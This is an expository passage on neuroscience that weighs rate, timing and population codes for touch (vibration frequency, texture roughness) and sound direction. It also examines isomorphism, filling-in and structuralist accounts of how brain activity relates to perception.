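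Firing rate, first-spike latency and spike timing all vary with a stimulus for simple reasons. When the excitatory input to a neuron grows, the neuron fires faster and its first spike comes sooner. When the input fluctuates, spikes tend to fall at the moments when it rises. Cariani and Baker therefore find it unsurprising that one sensory system often has several features that could carry the stimulus. A cell firing in step with a stimulus is also weak evidence that the brain uses the rhythm. Most neurons with a rhythmic input would fire this way whether or not the brain used the rhythm, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

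To find how small a difference an observer could detect from one feature of neural activity, a researcher presents two stimuli many times and measures the feature on each trial. The researcher then applies a fixed rule, such as choosing the stimulus that evoked more spikes, and counts how often the rule is right. Repeating this with larger and smaller differences between the stimuli gives a threshold, the smallest difference at which the rule is right on, say, 75% of trials. The researcher calculates the animal's own threshold from its choices in the same task.

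A feature that performs worse than the animal can be ruled out as the only basis for its judgements, but the researcher has to account for the number of cells. Averaging 100 equally good cells with independent noise lowers the threshold to a tenth of a single cell's, so a population may perform well even if each cell performs poorly. A feature that performs better than the animal remains a candidate, because some of the information may be lost at later stages. Cariani and Baker deny that, among codes with enough information, the one with the most is the most likely to be the one the brain uses.

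The consistency test that Johnson's group applied to roughness is often more decisive. Suppose people rate four surfaces, and a researcher calculates two features of the nerve's response to each. The numbers are invented.

| Surface | Roughness rating | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 30 | 12 |

Feature A would pass if there were only the first three surfaces. The ratings rise and then fall as A increases from 20 to 40, but each value of A goes with a single rating, so a later stage could compute the rating from A with a hump-shaped function. Feature A fails once surface 4 is included, because surfaces 2 and 4 have the same value of A but different ratings. Feature B passes on all four surfaces, since the rating is always half of B.

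The test works in only one direction. Surfaces 1 and 3 feel equally rough but differ in A, which doesn't count against A because a later stage of processing could discard the difference.

A feature can also pass because the experiment was too easy. If the stimuli never give the feature the same value twice, the experiment cannot rule it out. The researcher therefore needs stimuli for which the candidate features predict different results and, with real data, must judge whether two noisy values are the same. Even when a feature passes a demanding test, Cariani and Baker do not consider the code established without evidence that it causally affects the sensory judgement.

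### Vibration on the fingertip

Vibrations of about 5 to 50 hertz (cycles per second) cause a fluttering sensation. They drive quickly adapting cells in the primary somatosensory cortex, the first cortical area to process touch. These cells respond mainly to changes in pressure. During a 20-hertz vibration, one of these cells tends to fire at the same point in every 50-millisecond cycle, so its spikes look like a copy of the stimulus. Vernon Mountcastle's group proposed that the brain judges frequency from these regular intervals.

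Ranulfo Romo's laboratory in Mexico City tested this proposal in monkeys. A monkey felt two vibrations in turn and reported whether the second had a higher or lower frequency. Hernández, Zainos and Romo (2000), in *Neuronal correlates of sensory discrimination in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from quickly adapting cells during this task. Both the periodicity of the spikes and the firing rate varied with frequency, to different degrees in different cells. An observer using the firing rate would have had a threshold close to the monkey's, while one using the periodicity would have done far better.

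The agreement between the thresholds does not by itself show that the monkey uses firing rate. The monkey has many such cells, and averaging their responses should give it a much lower threshold than a single cell's unless the cells share most of their noise or the monkey combines them inefficiently. The agreement also doesn't rule out periodicity, since the monkey might use it and lose some of its precision later.

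The monkeys' mistakes are more informative because they allow the test that deCharms and Zador suggested, which checks whether chance fluctuations in a signal predict the animal's choices. Salinas, Hernández and colleagues (2000), in *Periodicity and Firing Rate As Candidate Neural Codes for the Frequency*, found that firing rate covaried with performance on single trials, but periodicity did not. They compared trials with the same stimuli, so a shared dependence on frequency cannot explain the result. But if a cell's rhythm is almost perfect on every trial, it varies very little, and any correlation with the choices would be hard to detect. The missing correlation is therefore weaker evidence against periodicity than the observed correlation is for firing rate.

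Changing how long a vibration lasts also helps distinguish the candidate features. If a cell fires once per cycle, a 20-hertz vibration produces 10 spikes in half a second and 15 in three-quarters of a second. The firing rate and the intervals between spikes stay the same, so the change would not affect a monkey that used either to judge frequency. A monkey that used the total number of spikes would mistake the longer vibration for a half-second vibration at 30 hertz.

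In *Neural codes for perceptual discrimination in primary somatosensory cortex*, Luna, Hernandez and colleagues (2005) compared five candidate codes: the intervals between spikes, the average firing rate, the total number of spikes, and the rate and total number of bursts, which are rapid clusters of spikes. Each contained enough information to discriminate between frequencies. But only a weighted count of spikes, with most of the weight on those from roughly the first 250 milliseconds, gave thresholds like the monkeys', covaried with their choices and accounted for the errors that changes in stimulus duration caused.

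A weighted spike count predicts a much smaller error than a plain count does. Suppose each spike in the first 250 milliseconds counts as 1 and each later spike as 0.2. The half-second vibration at 20 hertz then scores 6 and the longer one scores 7, the same as a half-second vibration at about 23 hertz. Few people would have picked this code by comparing graphs, because the intervals between spikes match frequency better.

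Romo's group found that the rhythm had almost disappeared in the secondary somatosensory cortex, a later stage of processing. Some cells there fired faster as the frequency rose, and others more slowly. A researcher looking for a copy of the stimulus would miss the cells that slowed down, just as they would miss cell Q in the example of the three lights.

Two cells with opposite responses can be more useful together than two cells that both fire faster as the frequency rises. Suppose one cell's rate in spikes per second is 20 plus the frequency, and another's is 70 minus the frequency. At 20 hertz they fire at 40 and 50, and at 30 hertz they fire at 50 and 40. If the monkey becomes more alert and both rates increase by 6, then at 20 hertz the first cell's rate alone would indicate 26 hertz. The difference between the two rates would still be 10, so a later stage that subtracted one from the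 other could still recover the correct frequency.

### Replacing the vibration with electrical pulses

Romo's group also tested whether activity in the primary cortex could cause the judgement. They placed electrodes among quickly adapting cells and replaced the second vibration with a train of current pulses. The monkeys still compared the two frequencies reliably, although both changed from trial to trial, and the researchers could not distinguish their performance from that with two real vibrations. In later experiments, performance fell when the electrodes were among slowly adapting cells, so the result depended on which cells were stimulated as well as on the pattern of pulses.

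Some of the trains were irregular. A regular 20-hertz train lasting half a second has 10 pulses spaced 50 milliseconds apart, while an irregular one has 10 pulses at uneven intervals. The monkeys judged both kinds almost equally well, which is strong evidence that they did not need a regular rhythm to do the task. The result is therefore also evidence against the most literal version of the idea that the cells copy the vibration.

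The result does not rule out other uses of timing. The average interval between pulses is the same in both trains, so an observer who averaged intervals would also judge them equally well. Monkeys can learn to distinguish regular trains from irregular ones with the same average rate, so information about regularity must reach later stages when the task requires it. *Factors Affecting Frequency Discrimination of Vibrotactile Stimuli* reports that irregularity in a real vibration makes its frequency harder for people to discriminate, although adaptation of the neurons could explain this.

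Faster pulses also feel stronger, so a monkey could choose the more intense stimulus without judging frequency. When experimenters later varied the strength of the pulses unpredictably, monkeys could still compare frequencies. Frequency must therefore affect the artificial sensation in some way that strength does not.

### Separating frequency from strength

Intensity is a problem for real vibrations too. In rats, the firing rate in the area that receives signals from the whiskers depends on the product of amplitude and frequency. A vibration of 10 hertz and 6 units of amplitude therefore evokes the same rate as one of 20 hertz and 3 units. As measured by firing rate, the two vibrations belong to the same equivalence class in Teller's sense.

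Romo's group had adjusted the amplitudes of the vibrations so that different frequencies would feel about equally strong and the monkeys couldn't simply choose the stronger one. But this meant that each frequency came with a particular amplitude, so a neural signal that depended on both could appear to depend on only one of them.

In *Disentangling temporal and rate codes in primate somatosensory cortex* (Callier, 2023), monkeys judged the frequency of vibrations that also varied in amplitude, which was irrelevant to the answer. They succeeded, but tended to judge stronger vibrations as higher in frequency. Changes in amplitude also distorted the frequency inferred from firing rates, but in the opposite direction to the monkeys' errors. The frequency inferred from spike timing hardly changed with amplitude, so timing alone could not explain the errors either.

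Callier proposes that spike timing provides the frequency of a vibration, and that the vibration's perceived strength then biases the judgement. *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex* (Harvey, Saal and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar division, in which the overall strength of the response carries amplitude and precisely timed spikes carry frequency. Callier's model seriously challenges the conclusion that Romo's group drew, because it comes from stimuli for which rate and timing give conflicting information about frequency.

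The two-part model could also explain why firing rate varied with the monkeys' choices in the Mexican experiments. On trials when the cells happened to fire more, the vibration may have felt stronger, which may have led the monkey to judge its frequency as higher. Rate would then influence the choice without being the code for frequency. The irregular pulse trains are harder to explain with this model, unless the monkeys judged them by strength or could extract frequency from uneven intervals.

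Both groups could be right about their own monkeys. Romo's monkeys compared frequencies below 50 hertz, where firing rate was a useful cue. Callier used frequencies up to 200 hertz and amplitudes that made firing rate misleading. Each set of monkeys may have learned in training to use whatever feature worked. Someone could test this by training one monkey on Romo's stimuli, then varying the amplitude without further training and seeing which errors it made.

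Cariani and Baker favor timing and consider the evidence for phase-locked coding of flutter and vibration strong. They note that people can distinguish vibration frequencies across a range from about 5 to above 300 hertz. This is a good argument for timing at high frequencies, because firing rates in the primary cortex do not reliably follow frequency above about 50 hertz. It is less persuasive for flutter, where rates follow frequency.

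Much of the clearest evidence that spike timing carries frequency comes from the nerves. *Multiplexing intensity and frequency sensations for artificial touch by modulating temporal features* describes experiments in which people felt pulses grouped into bursts. Suppose two-spike bursts begin every 50 milliseconds, with a silent gap of 35 milliseconds after each. The bursts repeat at 20 hertz, while the average firing rate is 40 spikes per second. If only the gap matters, the train should feel like regular pulses 35 milliseconds apart, or about 29 hertz. The gap explained people's judgements better than the repetition frequency, the average rate or the number of spikes in a burst. Perceived frequency therefore depends on spike timing in the nerve, but not on how often the pattern repeats, even though that repetition is what makes the spikes look like a copy of the vibration.

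The cortex may convert this timing into another form. *Tapping Into the Language of Touch*, a 2020 review, concludes that 50 years of research had found no easily interpretable code for vibration frequency in cortical neurons, apart from a possible special case in mice. deCharms and Zador point out that the relative timing of spikes strongly affects how connections between neurons change with experience, so a cortical circuit might need precisely timed spikes to work or learn even if their timing carried no message about the stimulus.

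### The roughness of a surface

Researchers were able to reject an obvious candidate for the feature of neural activity that carries roughness. Charles Connor, Kenneth Johnson and their colleagues asked people to rate the roughness of surfaces covered with raised dots, and recorded how touch fibres in monkeys responded to the same surfaces. Rated roughness increased with the spacing between dots up to about 3 millimetres, then decreased. At every spacing, surfaces with wider dots felt smoother.

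These ratings made the test demanding because roughness rises and then falls with spacing. If a feature only increased with spacing, roughness would have to rise and then fall as the feature increased. Changing the width of the dots tests whether the same relation still holds, as surface 4 did in the invented example. Connor and Johnson's group considered four codes: the average firing rate, the overall variation in firing rate, its variation from moment to moment, and its variation between nearby points on the skin. They rejected the average rate because it had no consistent relation to roughness across the surfaces.

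It was harder to separate variation over time from variation across the skin. When a surface moves under a finger, each fibre's firing changes as dots pass beneath it, and at any moment fibres above dots fire differently from fibres above gaps. Moving the dots closer together affects both kinds of variation. Connor and Johnson therefore varied the spacing along the direction of movement separately from the spacing across it. Spacing along the direction of movement largely determines how one fibre's rate fluctuates, but spacing in either direction affects the differences between neighbouring fibres. The results ruled out every candidate code except the one already described, variation across the skin in the firing of slowly adapting fibres, measured between fibres a couple of millimetres apart.

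This feature consists of differences within a population of fibres, so comparing one cell's tuning curve with the ratings would never reveal it. The experimenters recorded from one fibre at a time and shifted the surface sideways between sweeps, treating the sweeps as the responses of a row of similar fibres. Teller's homogeneity objection to the Mach-band explanation applies here too, since real neighbouring fibres vary. The argument for roughness is still much stronger than the Mach-band one, because the code had to account for many surfaces and several alternatives failed.

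Raised dots are also a small sample of the things people touch. Nerve fibres a millimetre or more apart are too widely spaced to capture the fine weave of a fabric as a spatial pattern. According to Long, Lieber and Bensmaia in *Texture is encoded in precise temporal spiking patterns in primate somatosensory cortex*, spatial patterns of activity in the nerves carry coarse features, and the timing of spikes as the skin moves over a surface carries fine ones. Fibres from Pacinian corpuscles, receptors that respond to rapid vibration, spike with a precision of about 1 to 5 milliseconds. The slowly adapting fibres that did so well with raised dots carry little information in their timing.

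In 2017 Lieber and Bensmaia's group extended the roughness test to natural textures and found that variation in neural activity across both space and time contributed to the ratings. The code that accounted for the roughness of dot patterns is therefore incomplete as an account of texture. Johnson's conclusion about dots can still hold, but a relation that is consistent across one set of stimuli may fail on a more varied set.

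Firing rate may still be a candidate code for roughness in the cortex, even though the average rate of the nerve fibres is the wrong code. *Responses in primary somatosensory cortex of rhesus monkey to controlled application* (1996) describes quickly adapting cells whose responses changed steadily with the width of the grooves in a grating, without obviously reproducing its rhythm. It suggests that processing within the cortex might blur the temporal pattern and produce a firing rate proportional to perceived roughness. If so, a later cell could compare its inputs and fire at a rate that reflects their spatial variation.

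Long and colleagues moved everyday textures across the fingertips of awake macaques to test whether the temporal code was still present in the cortex. They found that precise spike patterns there also carried information about texture. But they acknowledge that rate and timing are much harder to separate in the cortex than in the nerve, because cortical cells differ so much in how their firing rates respond. With enough different cells, the pattern of rates across the population could identify a texture without any information from spike timing.

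Comparing candidate features with behaviour could help to decide between them. Zuo, Safaai and colleagues (2015) recorded from rats that identified surfaces with their whiskers. Spike timing carried more information about texture than firing rate did and better predicted the rats' choices, although both features contributed. In the vibration task, the same kind of test favoured rate over periodicity. The difference could come from the species, the stimulus or the measure of timing, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature the cortex uses.

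### The direction of a sound

A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. The delay is less than a thousandth of a second, even for a human head, but it is an important cue to direction. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how the brain could measure this delay. In his model, each cell in a row receives input from both ears and fires most when the two signals arrive together. The axons from the ears act as delay lines, because signals take longer to travel along a longer axon.

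Suppose a sound reaches the right ear 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) before the left. If the signal from the right ear takes 100 microseconds longer to travel to a particular cell than the signal from the left, both arrive together and that cell fires fastest. Sounds from other directions most strongly activate cells with other delays. The row of cells therefore converts a time difference into a position, and a later stage can use the position of the most active cell to identify the sound's direction.

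Jeffress's model combines a temporal code with a channel code. Cariani and Baker's general case for timing is strongest here, because the brain needs the difference in arrival time between the ears, and averaging firing rates over half a second would destroy that information. Even if later cells represent direction by their firing rates, spikes from the two ears must first be timed precisely enough to compare.

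The barn owl has a very similar arrangement. Masakazu Konishi and his colleagues found that axons carrying signals from the two ears enter a brainstem nucleus from opposite sides and delay them by graded amounts. In the midbrain, Eric Knudsen and Konishi found a map of auditory space, in which cells respond to sounds from particular directions and neighbouring cells prefer neighbouring directions.

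Other evidence suggests that the owl uses this information. The map sends its output to the optic tectum, a midbrain structure that helps control where the owl looks, and electrical stimulation there turns the owl's head in a direction that depends on the site. But turning to the right place depends on which movement each cell's activity produces. If someone could rearrange the cells without changing their connections or the timing of their signals, the owl would still turn correctly, even though the map would lose its orderly layout.

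Researchers long expected mammals to have a similar row of cells, but in 2001 David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer reported recordings from the guinea pig midbrain that conflicted with Jeffress's model. In that model, cells tuned to the same pitch should prefer different delays, spread over the range that the animal's head can produce. The guinea pig cells instead tended to prefer a delay of about one-eighth of a cycle of the frequency they were most sensitive to, with the sound reaching the opposite ear first.

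| Sound frequency | Duration of one cycle | One-eighth of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 250 hertz | 4,000 microseconds | 500 microseconds |
| 500 hertz | 2,000 microseconds | 250 microseconds |
| 1,000 hertz | 1,000 microseconds | 125 microseconds |

A cell tuned to 250 hertz would fire fastest when a sound reaches one ear 500 microseconds before the other. A guinea pig's head is too small for a natural source to produce that delay, so the cell's peak rate cannot indicate a sound's direction. But its rate still changes as a sound moves across the space in front of the animal.

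McAlpine and colleagues proposed that the brain compares activity in two broad channels. As a sound moves from left to right, cells in the left midbrain fire faster and cells in the right midbrain fire more slowly, so the balance between them indicates the sound's direction. The sides of the tuning curves matter more than the peaks because a small movement of the sound changes the firing rate more on the sides. In a simplified cell with a maximum of 50 spikes per second, a smooth wave-shaped tuning curve and a preferred delay of 250 microseconds at 500 hertz, shifting the delay by 20 microseconds from straight ahead changes the rate by about 1.1 spikes per second, compared with 0.05 for the same shift at the peak.

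This is consistent with people locating sounds most accurately when the sounds are straight ahead. But a map with more cells for sounds in front could produce the same advantage, so the match in accuracy doesn't favor either account.

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, objects to describing such cells as codes at all. He argues that when we say a neuron encodes an experimental parameter, the code depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's response does not carry. A rate of 30 spikes per second in one of the guinea pig's cells might indicate one direction for a loud, low sound and another for a quiet, higher one. The experimenter knows which sound was playing, but the animal has to work that out as well as the direction.

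In 2013, Dan Goodman, Victor Benichoux and Brette compared ways of estimating a sound's direction from simulated neural responses while varying the sound's spectrum, the background noise and the way sound bends around the head. The summed activity of each hemisphere did not contain enough information to match behaviour reliably. Estimates that used the different tuning of individual cells were much more robust. This counts against the simplest two-channel account, although one with separate pairs of channels for different sound frequencies would lose less information.

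The effects of brain damage are also hard to explain if an animal must compare its two hemispheres to locate a sound. Damage to the auditory pathway on one side should then impair localisation on both sides, but cats with such damage mainly have trouble with sounds on the opposite side. A defender of broad channels can reply that each hemisphere contains some cells that respond most to sounds on the left and others that respond most to sounds on the right. Recordings from cat auditory cortex support this, but the code is then no longer a simple comparison between hemispheres.

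Brette also argues that spikes are actions in a system with circular causes, which researchers misdescribe as a chain from stimulus to code to percept. A better code would not answer this objection. An animal that hears a sound can turn its head, which changes the delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other. An experiment that fixes the animal's head leaves out this feedback. His objection is a good reason to test candidate codes in animals that can move, and to vary sounds in ways the animal cannot predict. It doesn't make the search for a code pointless, because the owl's map and the guinea pig's broad channels predict different effects of stimulation and damage.

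The two arrangements may also solve different problems. In 2004 Nicol Harper and McAlpine calculated which set of preferred delays would measure direction most accurately for a given head size and sound frequency. For small heads and low frequencies, two groups of cells with preferred delays outside the natural range had an advantage. For large heads or high frequencies, an even spread of delays within the range did better, which fits the owl, since it locates sounds using unusually high frequencies. For human heads, the best arrangement changed at about 400 hertz. Calculating the best code cannot show which one evolved, and researchers can rarely record from single cells in the human brainstem, so the arrangement that people use remains in dispute.

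## Judging spatial likeness between brain activity and perception

The barn owl's ability to turn towards a sound does not depend on the orderly layout of its auditory map. Some vision scientists have nevertheless argued that experience depends on such a layout. They say that when a person sees a uniform grey square, some part of the visual cortex must contain a matching region of uniform activity.

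### What Köhler meant by shared structure

Wolfgang Köhler's principle of isomorphism is looser than this. Köhler wrote in 1929, in a passage that Vernazzani quotes, that experienced order in space is "structurally identical with a functional order" in the underlying brain processes. If a person saw three dots in a row and the brain contained a picture of them, the active patch for the middle dot would lie between the other two. Köhler required only that the process for the middle dot come between the other two processes in how they affect one another, for example because any influence between the outer two passes through it.

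The anatomy of the visual system also makes a picture in the brain unlikely. Each half of a scene activates the opposite side of the brain, so a line across the centre of gaze activates two separate patches of cortex, yet people see one unbroken line. The centre of gaze also takes up far more cortex than an equal area further out, which distorts distances but keeps most neighbouring points next to each other within each half.

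Köhler left colour and brightness out of his principle. Modern researchers go further than he did when they expect the amount of activity at each point in the cortex to match the brightness a person sees at the corresponding point in the scene.

### Electric fields in the cortex

Köhler thought that electric currents could provide the functional order. He proposed that activity in the visual cortex produces steady currents, which spread through the surrounding tissue instead of only along nerve fibres. The currents produced in response to different parts of a scene would interact to form a field with the organisation that the person sees.

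Köhler used this idea to explain figural after-effects. After someone has stared at a shape for a while, other shapes near the same place can look shifted away from it. He suggested that the first shape's current makes the tissue conduct less well, so later currents take a different path.

Köhler also applied isomorphism to the mind–body problem, writing in 1960 that if brain processes and the experiences they produce had different structures, this would prove dualism, the view that mind and brain are distinct. Lindahl and Århem (2016), in *Consciousness and Neural Force Fields*, argue that even Köhler's theory presupposes that consciousness and the brain act on each other. The field hypothesis can be tested without settling the mind–body problem, because it predicts that changing how current flows through the cortex will change what an animal sees.

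In 1951 Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes tested this prediction in two monkeys. They laid strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of one and inserted gold pins into the visual cortex of the other. Gold conducts much better than brain tissue, so it should have diverted the currents and distorted the field. Both monkeys could still distinguish visual patterns they had learned before the operation.

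Roger Sperry had already made vertical cuts through the part of the cortex that controls a monkey's arm, and found surprisingly little effect on coordination. He concluded that places in the cortex interact almost entirely through fibres in the white matter below. In 1955 he and his colleagues tested vision in cats trained to distinguish a triangle from increasingly similar shapes. They made many fine cuts in the visual cortex of some cats and implanted tantalum wires, which conduct electricity, in others. In a separate experiment they inserted plates of mica, an insulator. The cats could still distinguish very similar shapes, with only modest losses.

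Köhler objected to the test with gold because metal in contact with tissue polarises. Charge builds up where the two meet and opposes the current, so the gold might soon have stopped diverting it. Mica doesn't have this problem, but a defender of his theory could say that the currents flowed around the plates and kept the same topology.

That defence is hard to reconcile with the cats' fine discriminations. Two slightly different triangles have the same topology, so their fields could differ only in more exact shape, which the plates should have changed. The plates might have distorted both fields in a similar way and left them distinguishable, but the cats should then have had to relearn much of the task.

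These experiments are strong evidence against Köhler's electric fields and much weaker evidence against isomorphism. Nerve fibres could also provide a functional order like the one people experience, and Sperry's cuts spared most of the fibres below the cortex.

### Two explanations of an illusory surface

The Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusion consists of two grey rectangles side by side. They have the same luminance except in a narrow strip along their shared border, where the left rectangle becomes lighter towards the border and the right one becomes darker. People see two uniform rectangles, with the left one lighter than the right.

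Many cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to edges and weakly to uniform areas. According to one explanation of the illusion, the brain uses the signals from the border to fill in the rest of each rectangle. Suppose each rectangle corresponds to five patches of cortex. The border produces a signal of +10 in the nearest patch on the left and −10 in the nearest patch on the right, and the other patches start at 0. If activity spreads evenly within each rectangle but can't cross the border, every patch on the left ends up at +2 and every patch on the right at −2. The activity then has the same shape as the percept, with two flat regions and a step between them.

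The other explanation is that the signals of +10 and −10 are enough. They indicate that the left side is lighter at the border, and no other edge indicates a change further away. Later stages can therefore treat the whole left rectangle as lighter, even if its interior evokes no activity. Floyd Ratliff and Lawrence Sirovich defended this view in 1978. As Pessoa and colleagues report, they argued that activity near the edges might itself be the final stage, and that researchers should not add a filling-in stage without physiological evidence.

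Both explanations predict that people will see the illusion, so the illusion alone cannot distinguish between them.

In *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, Dennett (1992) objected to the idea that the brain fills things in. He compared two ways of storing a coloured picture. A bit-map gives a colour value for every pixel, while a colour-by-numbers drawing gives one number for each outlined region. Both contain the information that a region is pink, but only the bit-map repeats it across the region. Similarly, the sentence "The moon goes round the earth" represents continuous motion without moving. We therefore cannot infer that the brain represents a surface with uniform activity just because the surface looks uniform.

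His best example is a room whose wallpaper repeats the same portrait of Marilyn Monroe hundreds of times. A visitor sees every portrait as Marilyn, although only the few near the centre of gaze are sharp enough to identify. The visual system must be treating the others as copies of the same portrait without filling in their details.

Dennett thought that people are tempted to expect a filled-in picture because they imagine someone inside the head who has to look at it. If the brain has already identified a region as pink, it doesn't need to paint the region for an inner viewer. But he conceded that whether the brain uses something like a bit-map or a single label is an empirical question. He said it would be impressive if an experiment showed colour spreading slowly outward from the lines that cause an illusion until it reached the edge of the region.

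### Analytic isomorphism and the bridge locus

Dejan Todorović defended the filling-in explanation in 1987. He argued that, on an isomorphic approach, a pattern of activity must have the same shape as the percept to be its ultimate neural foundation. He also thought that anyone who believes perceptual states are neural states, at some level of description, may find a shape-preserving mapping easier to accept.

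His "ultimate foundation" was what Davida Teller and Edward Pugh had called the bridge locus, a set of neurons whose activity is the immediate substrate of perception. A particular pattern of activity there is necessary for a particular percept, and activity elsewhere in the visual system matters only because it helps produce that pattern. Teller and Pugh thought the bridge locus was certainly not in the retina, because stimulating the right neurons directly would presumably produce the percept without a retina.

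Pessoa and colleagues use the term "analytic isomorphism" for the doctrine that an adequate explanation of perception must identify a bridge locus where neural activity is isomorphic to the experience. In the Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusion, people see two flat regions of different brightness that are present in neither the stimulus nor the edge signals. Someone who accepts the doctrine must therefore conclude, without any neural recordings, that neural filling-in occurs.

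Pessoa and colleagues reject the doctrine for two reasons. They see little evidence for a final stage, since visual areas send signals back and forth and many of them may contribute to a percept together. They also think the doctrine is not useful for describing distributed activity that changes from moment to moment, even in Todorović's version, which accepts that the bridge locus might include several types of neuron in more than one area.

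Their other objection is that the shape a person sees is doubtful evidence of the shape of a brain state, even if percepts are identical to brain states. Each individual percept might be identical to some brain state, but the same type of percept might occur with many types of brain state, which need not share a shape. Even if each type of percept were identical to one type of brain state, a percept of a square could be a brain process that isn't square, because squareness belongs to what the person sees.

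Unlike Dennett, who is generally suspicious of filling-in, Pessoa and colleagues think experiments can show that it happens in particular cases. One of their examples is the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors. If people look at a moving pattern around the blind spot of one eye, the motion appears to continue across it. In 1995 Ikuya Murakami tested the corresponding place in the other eye and found a motion after-effect, in which stationary things seem to move the opposite way, so the brain had not simply ignored the gap. This is evidence for neural completion but not for isomorphism, because a signal for motion could have caused the after-effect without being laid out like the pattern.

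### Timing the spread of brightness

If brightness spreads inward from the edges of a surface, it should take longer to reach the middle of a large surface than a small one. In 1991 Michael Paradiso and Ken Nakayama tried to interrupt this spread. They flashed a bright disk for 16 milliseconds, then a mask made of lines or a circle. When the mask appeared 50 to 100 milliseconds after the disk, the middle of the disk looked much darker. A later mask had little effect. The further the mask's contours were from the disk's edge, the longer the delay that produced the most darkening.

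Paradiso and Nakayama calculated that brightness would have to travel inward at 110 to 150 degrees of visual angle per second, where one degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. At that speed, it would cover 5 degrees in about 33 to 46 milliseconds. This is the kind of evidence Dennett had asked for, although it concerns brightness, not colour. If the brain gave the whole disk one label, there would be no obvious reason for a larger disk to take longer.

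Experiments with slowly changing displays also suggest that a signal spreads inward from the edge of a patch. If the area around a grey patch alternates between light and dark, the patch seems to change too, although its luminance stays the same. The apparent change became much weaker when the alternation was faster than about 2.5 cycles per second, and a later study found that larger patches needed slower alternation for the change to appear. A spreading signal would explain both results, because a fast alternation would reverse it before it reached the middle.

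These delays don't prove that activity spreads from point to point, because cells that combine signals from a wide area might respond later than cells that cover a small one. Brightness would then seem to take longer to develop in a larger surface. In 2008, Barbara Blakeslee and Mark McCourt reported that a surface's surroundings can affect its brightness almost instantly, so slow spreading cannot explain every case where one region changes another's apparent brightness.

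### Recordings from the visual cortex

Peter De Weerd and colleagues (1995) studied a textured display with a hole in it. Human observers looked at a point 8 degrees away and reported when the texture seemed to fill the hole. Larger holes, in a range from 1 to 12.8 degrees across, took longer to fill. The researchers then recorded from cells in two awake monkeys looking steadily at the same displays. They placed the hole over each cell's receptive field, the area of the scene where a stimulus affects the cell.

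Some cells in V2 and V3, two areas that receive signals from the primary visual cortex (V1), at first fired less to a texture with a hole than to a complete texture. Over several seconds, their firing rose to about the rate for the complete texture. This rise took longer for larger holes, as did the human observers' reports.

A match across several hole sizes is better evidence than a single rising curve. The comparison with an unbroken texture also shows that the cells fired as much as they would have without a hole. But the monkeys did not report what they saw, so the researchers had to compare monkey cells with human judgements. The recordings also don't show how the cells' activity rose. A signal might have spread inward from the edge, or the brain might have labelled the whole region in a way that increased the firing of every cell within the region. Recording at several distances from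 the edge would help distinguish these possibilities, because cells near the edge should change first if the signal spreads inward.

Rüdiger von der Heydt, Howard Friedman and Hong Zhou (2003) obtained a different result with colour. When someone looks steadily at a disk inside a ring of another colour, the disk can gradually seem to take on the ring's colour. The researchers trained monkeys to report colour changes and found evidence that the animals saw this too. In V1 and V2, cells that responded to the colour of the disk's interior continued to follow its physical colour as the illusion developed, while the signals from cells that responded to its edge weakened.

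This supports the idea that the brain stops treating the disk as a separate surface once the edge signal has faded. Von der Heydt and colleagues described this explanation as a symbolic alternative to isomorphic filling-in, because the brain would associate a colour with a region without representing that colour at every point. Their result is strong evidence against a filled-in colour map in the cells they recorded, but a later brain area could still contain one.

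Frans Cornelissen and colleagues (2006) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, to test whether people's visual cortex shows filling-in. They changed the brightness or colour of the area around a surface, so that the surface seemed to change although it was physically constant. They found no corresponding change in activity in the part of V1 or nearby visual maps that represented the surface. Their analysis suggested that responses to an edge extend far from the edge.

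In 1996 Andrew Rossi and colleagues found cells in the cat's primary visual cortex whose responses followed perceived brightness even when the light in their receptive fields did not change. Cornelissen's group suggested that such cells might instead be responding to distant edges. But each measurement in the group's scans combined the activity of many thousands of neurons. If some cells fired faster as the surface seemed to brighten and an equal number fired more slowly, the scanner might have detected no change.

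The disagreement may also reflect differences between texture, colour and brightness. Pessoa and colleagues warned against general claims about filling-in because different kinds of completion may have different mechanisms. The climbing cells are evidence for neural completion of texture, but they give no reason to expect a filled-in map of colour.

### Structuralism about conscious experience

The most active current defence of isomorphism is what Holger Lyre (2022) calls, in his version, neurophenomenal structuralism. It holds that an experience gets its character from its relations to other experiences. Part of what it is like to see orange, for instance, is that orange looks more similar to red than to blue. In 2021 Sascha Fink, Lukas Kob and Lyre proposed that the neural activity underlying such experiences should preserve these relations, which it could do without forming a picture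 in the cortex.

Structuralists still have to choose which neural activity to compare with experience. As Vernazzani describes the debate, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson argued that the receptive fields of single cells cannot match perceptual content, because perception presents a world and its parts depend on the whole. Jean Petitot replied that they had chosen the wrong level, and that the match appears in how larger populations of cells are organised. Vernazzani doubts that isomorphism helps researchers find the neural basis of experience, but suggests that it might have a more modest use as a sign that a mathematical description of perceptual content is robust.

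Colour provides some of the evidence for structuralism. In 2009 Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger scanned people's brains while they looked at different colours. The researchers could identify the colours from activity in several visual areas, including V1. But the similarities between activity patterns matched the similarities between perceived colours only in V4 and a neighbouring area. This match makes V4 a better candidate than V1 for the neural basis of colour experience, even though both areas carry information about colour. It doesn't show that changing the relations among V4's patterns would change how similar the colours look.

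This kind of match also does not support filling-in. Dennett noted that the numbers in a colour-by-numbers code could preserve relations such as which colours lie between which others. A brain that gave each surface one such number could meet the structuralist's requirement without any activity spreading across the surface.

The evidence on experienced space comes closer to Köhler's original idea. In 2017 Chen Song, Andrew Haun and Giulio Tononi proposed that the distance people see between two places depends on the strength of the connections between the corresponding cells in the visual cortex. To strengthen those connections, they repeatedly flashed pairs of dots together at two locations. After this training, people saw the locations as closer together. Untrained places further out on the same line also seemed closer, as one would expect if an influence between them had to pass through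 the strengthened connection.

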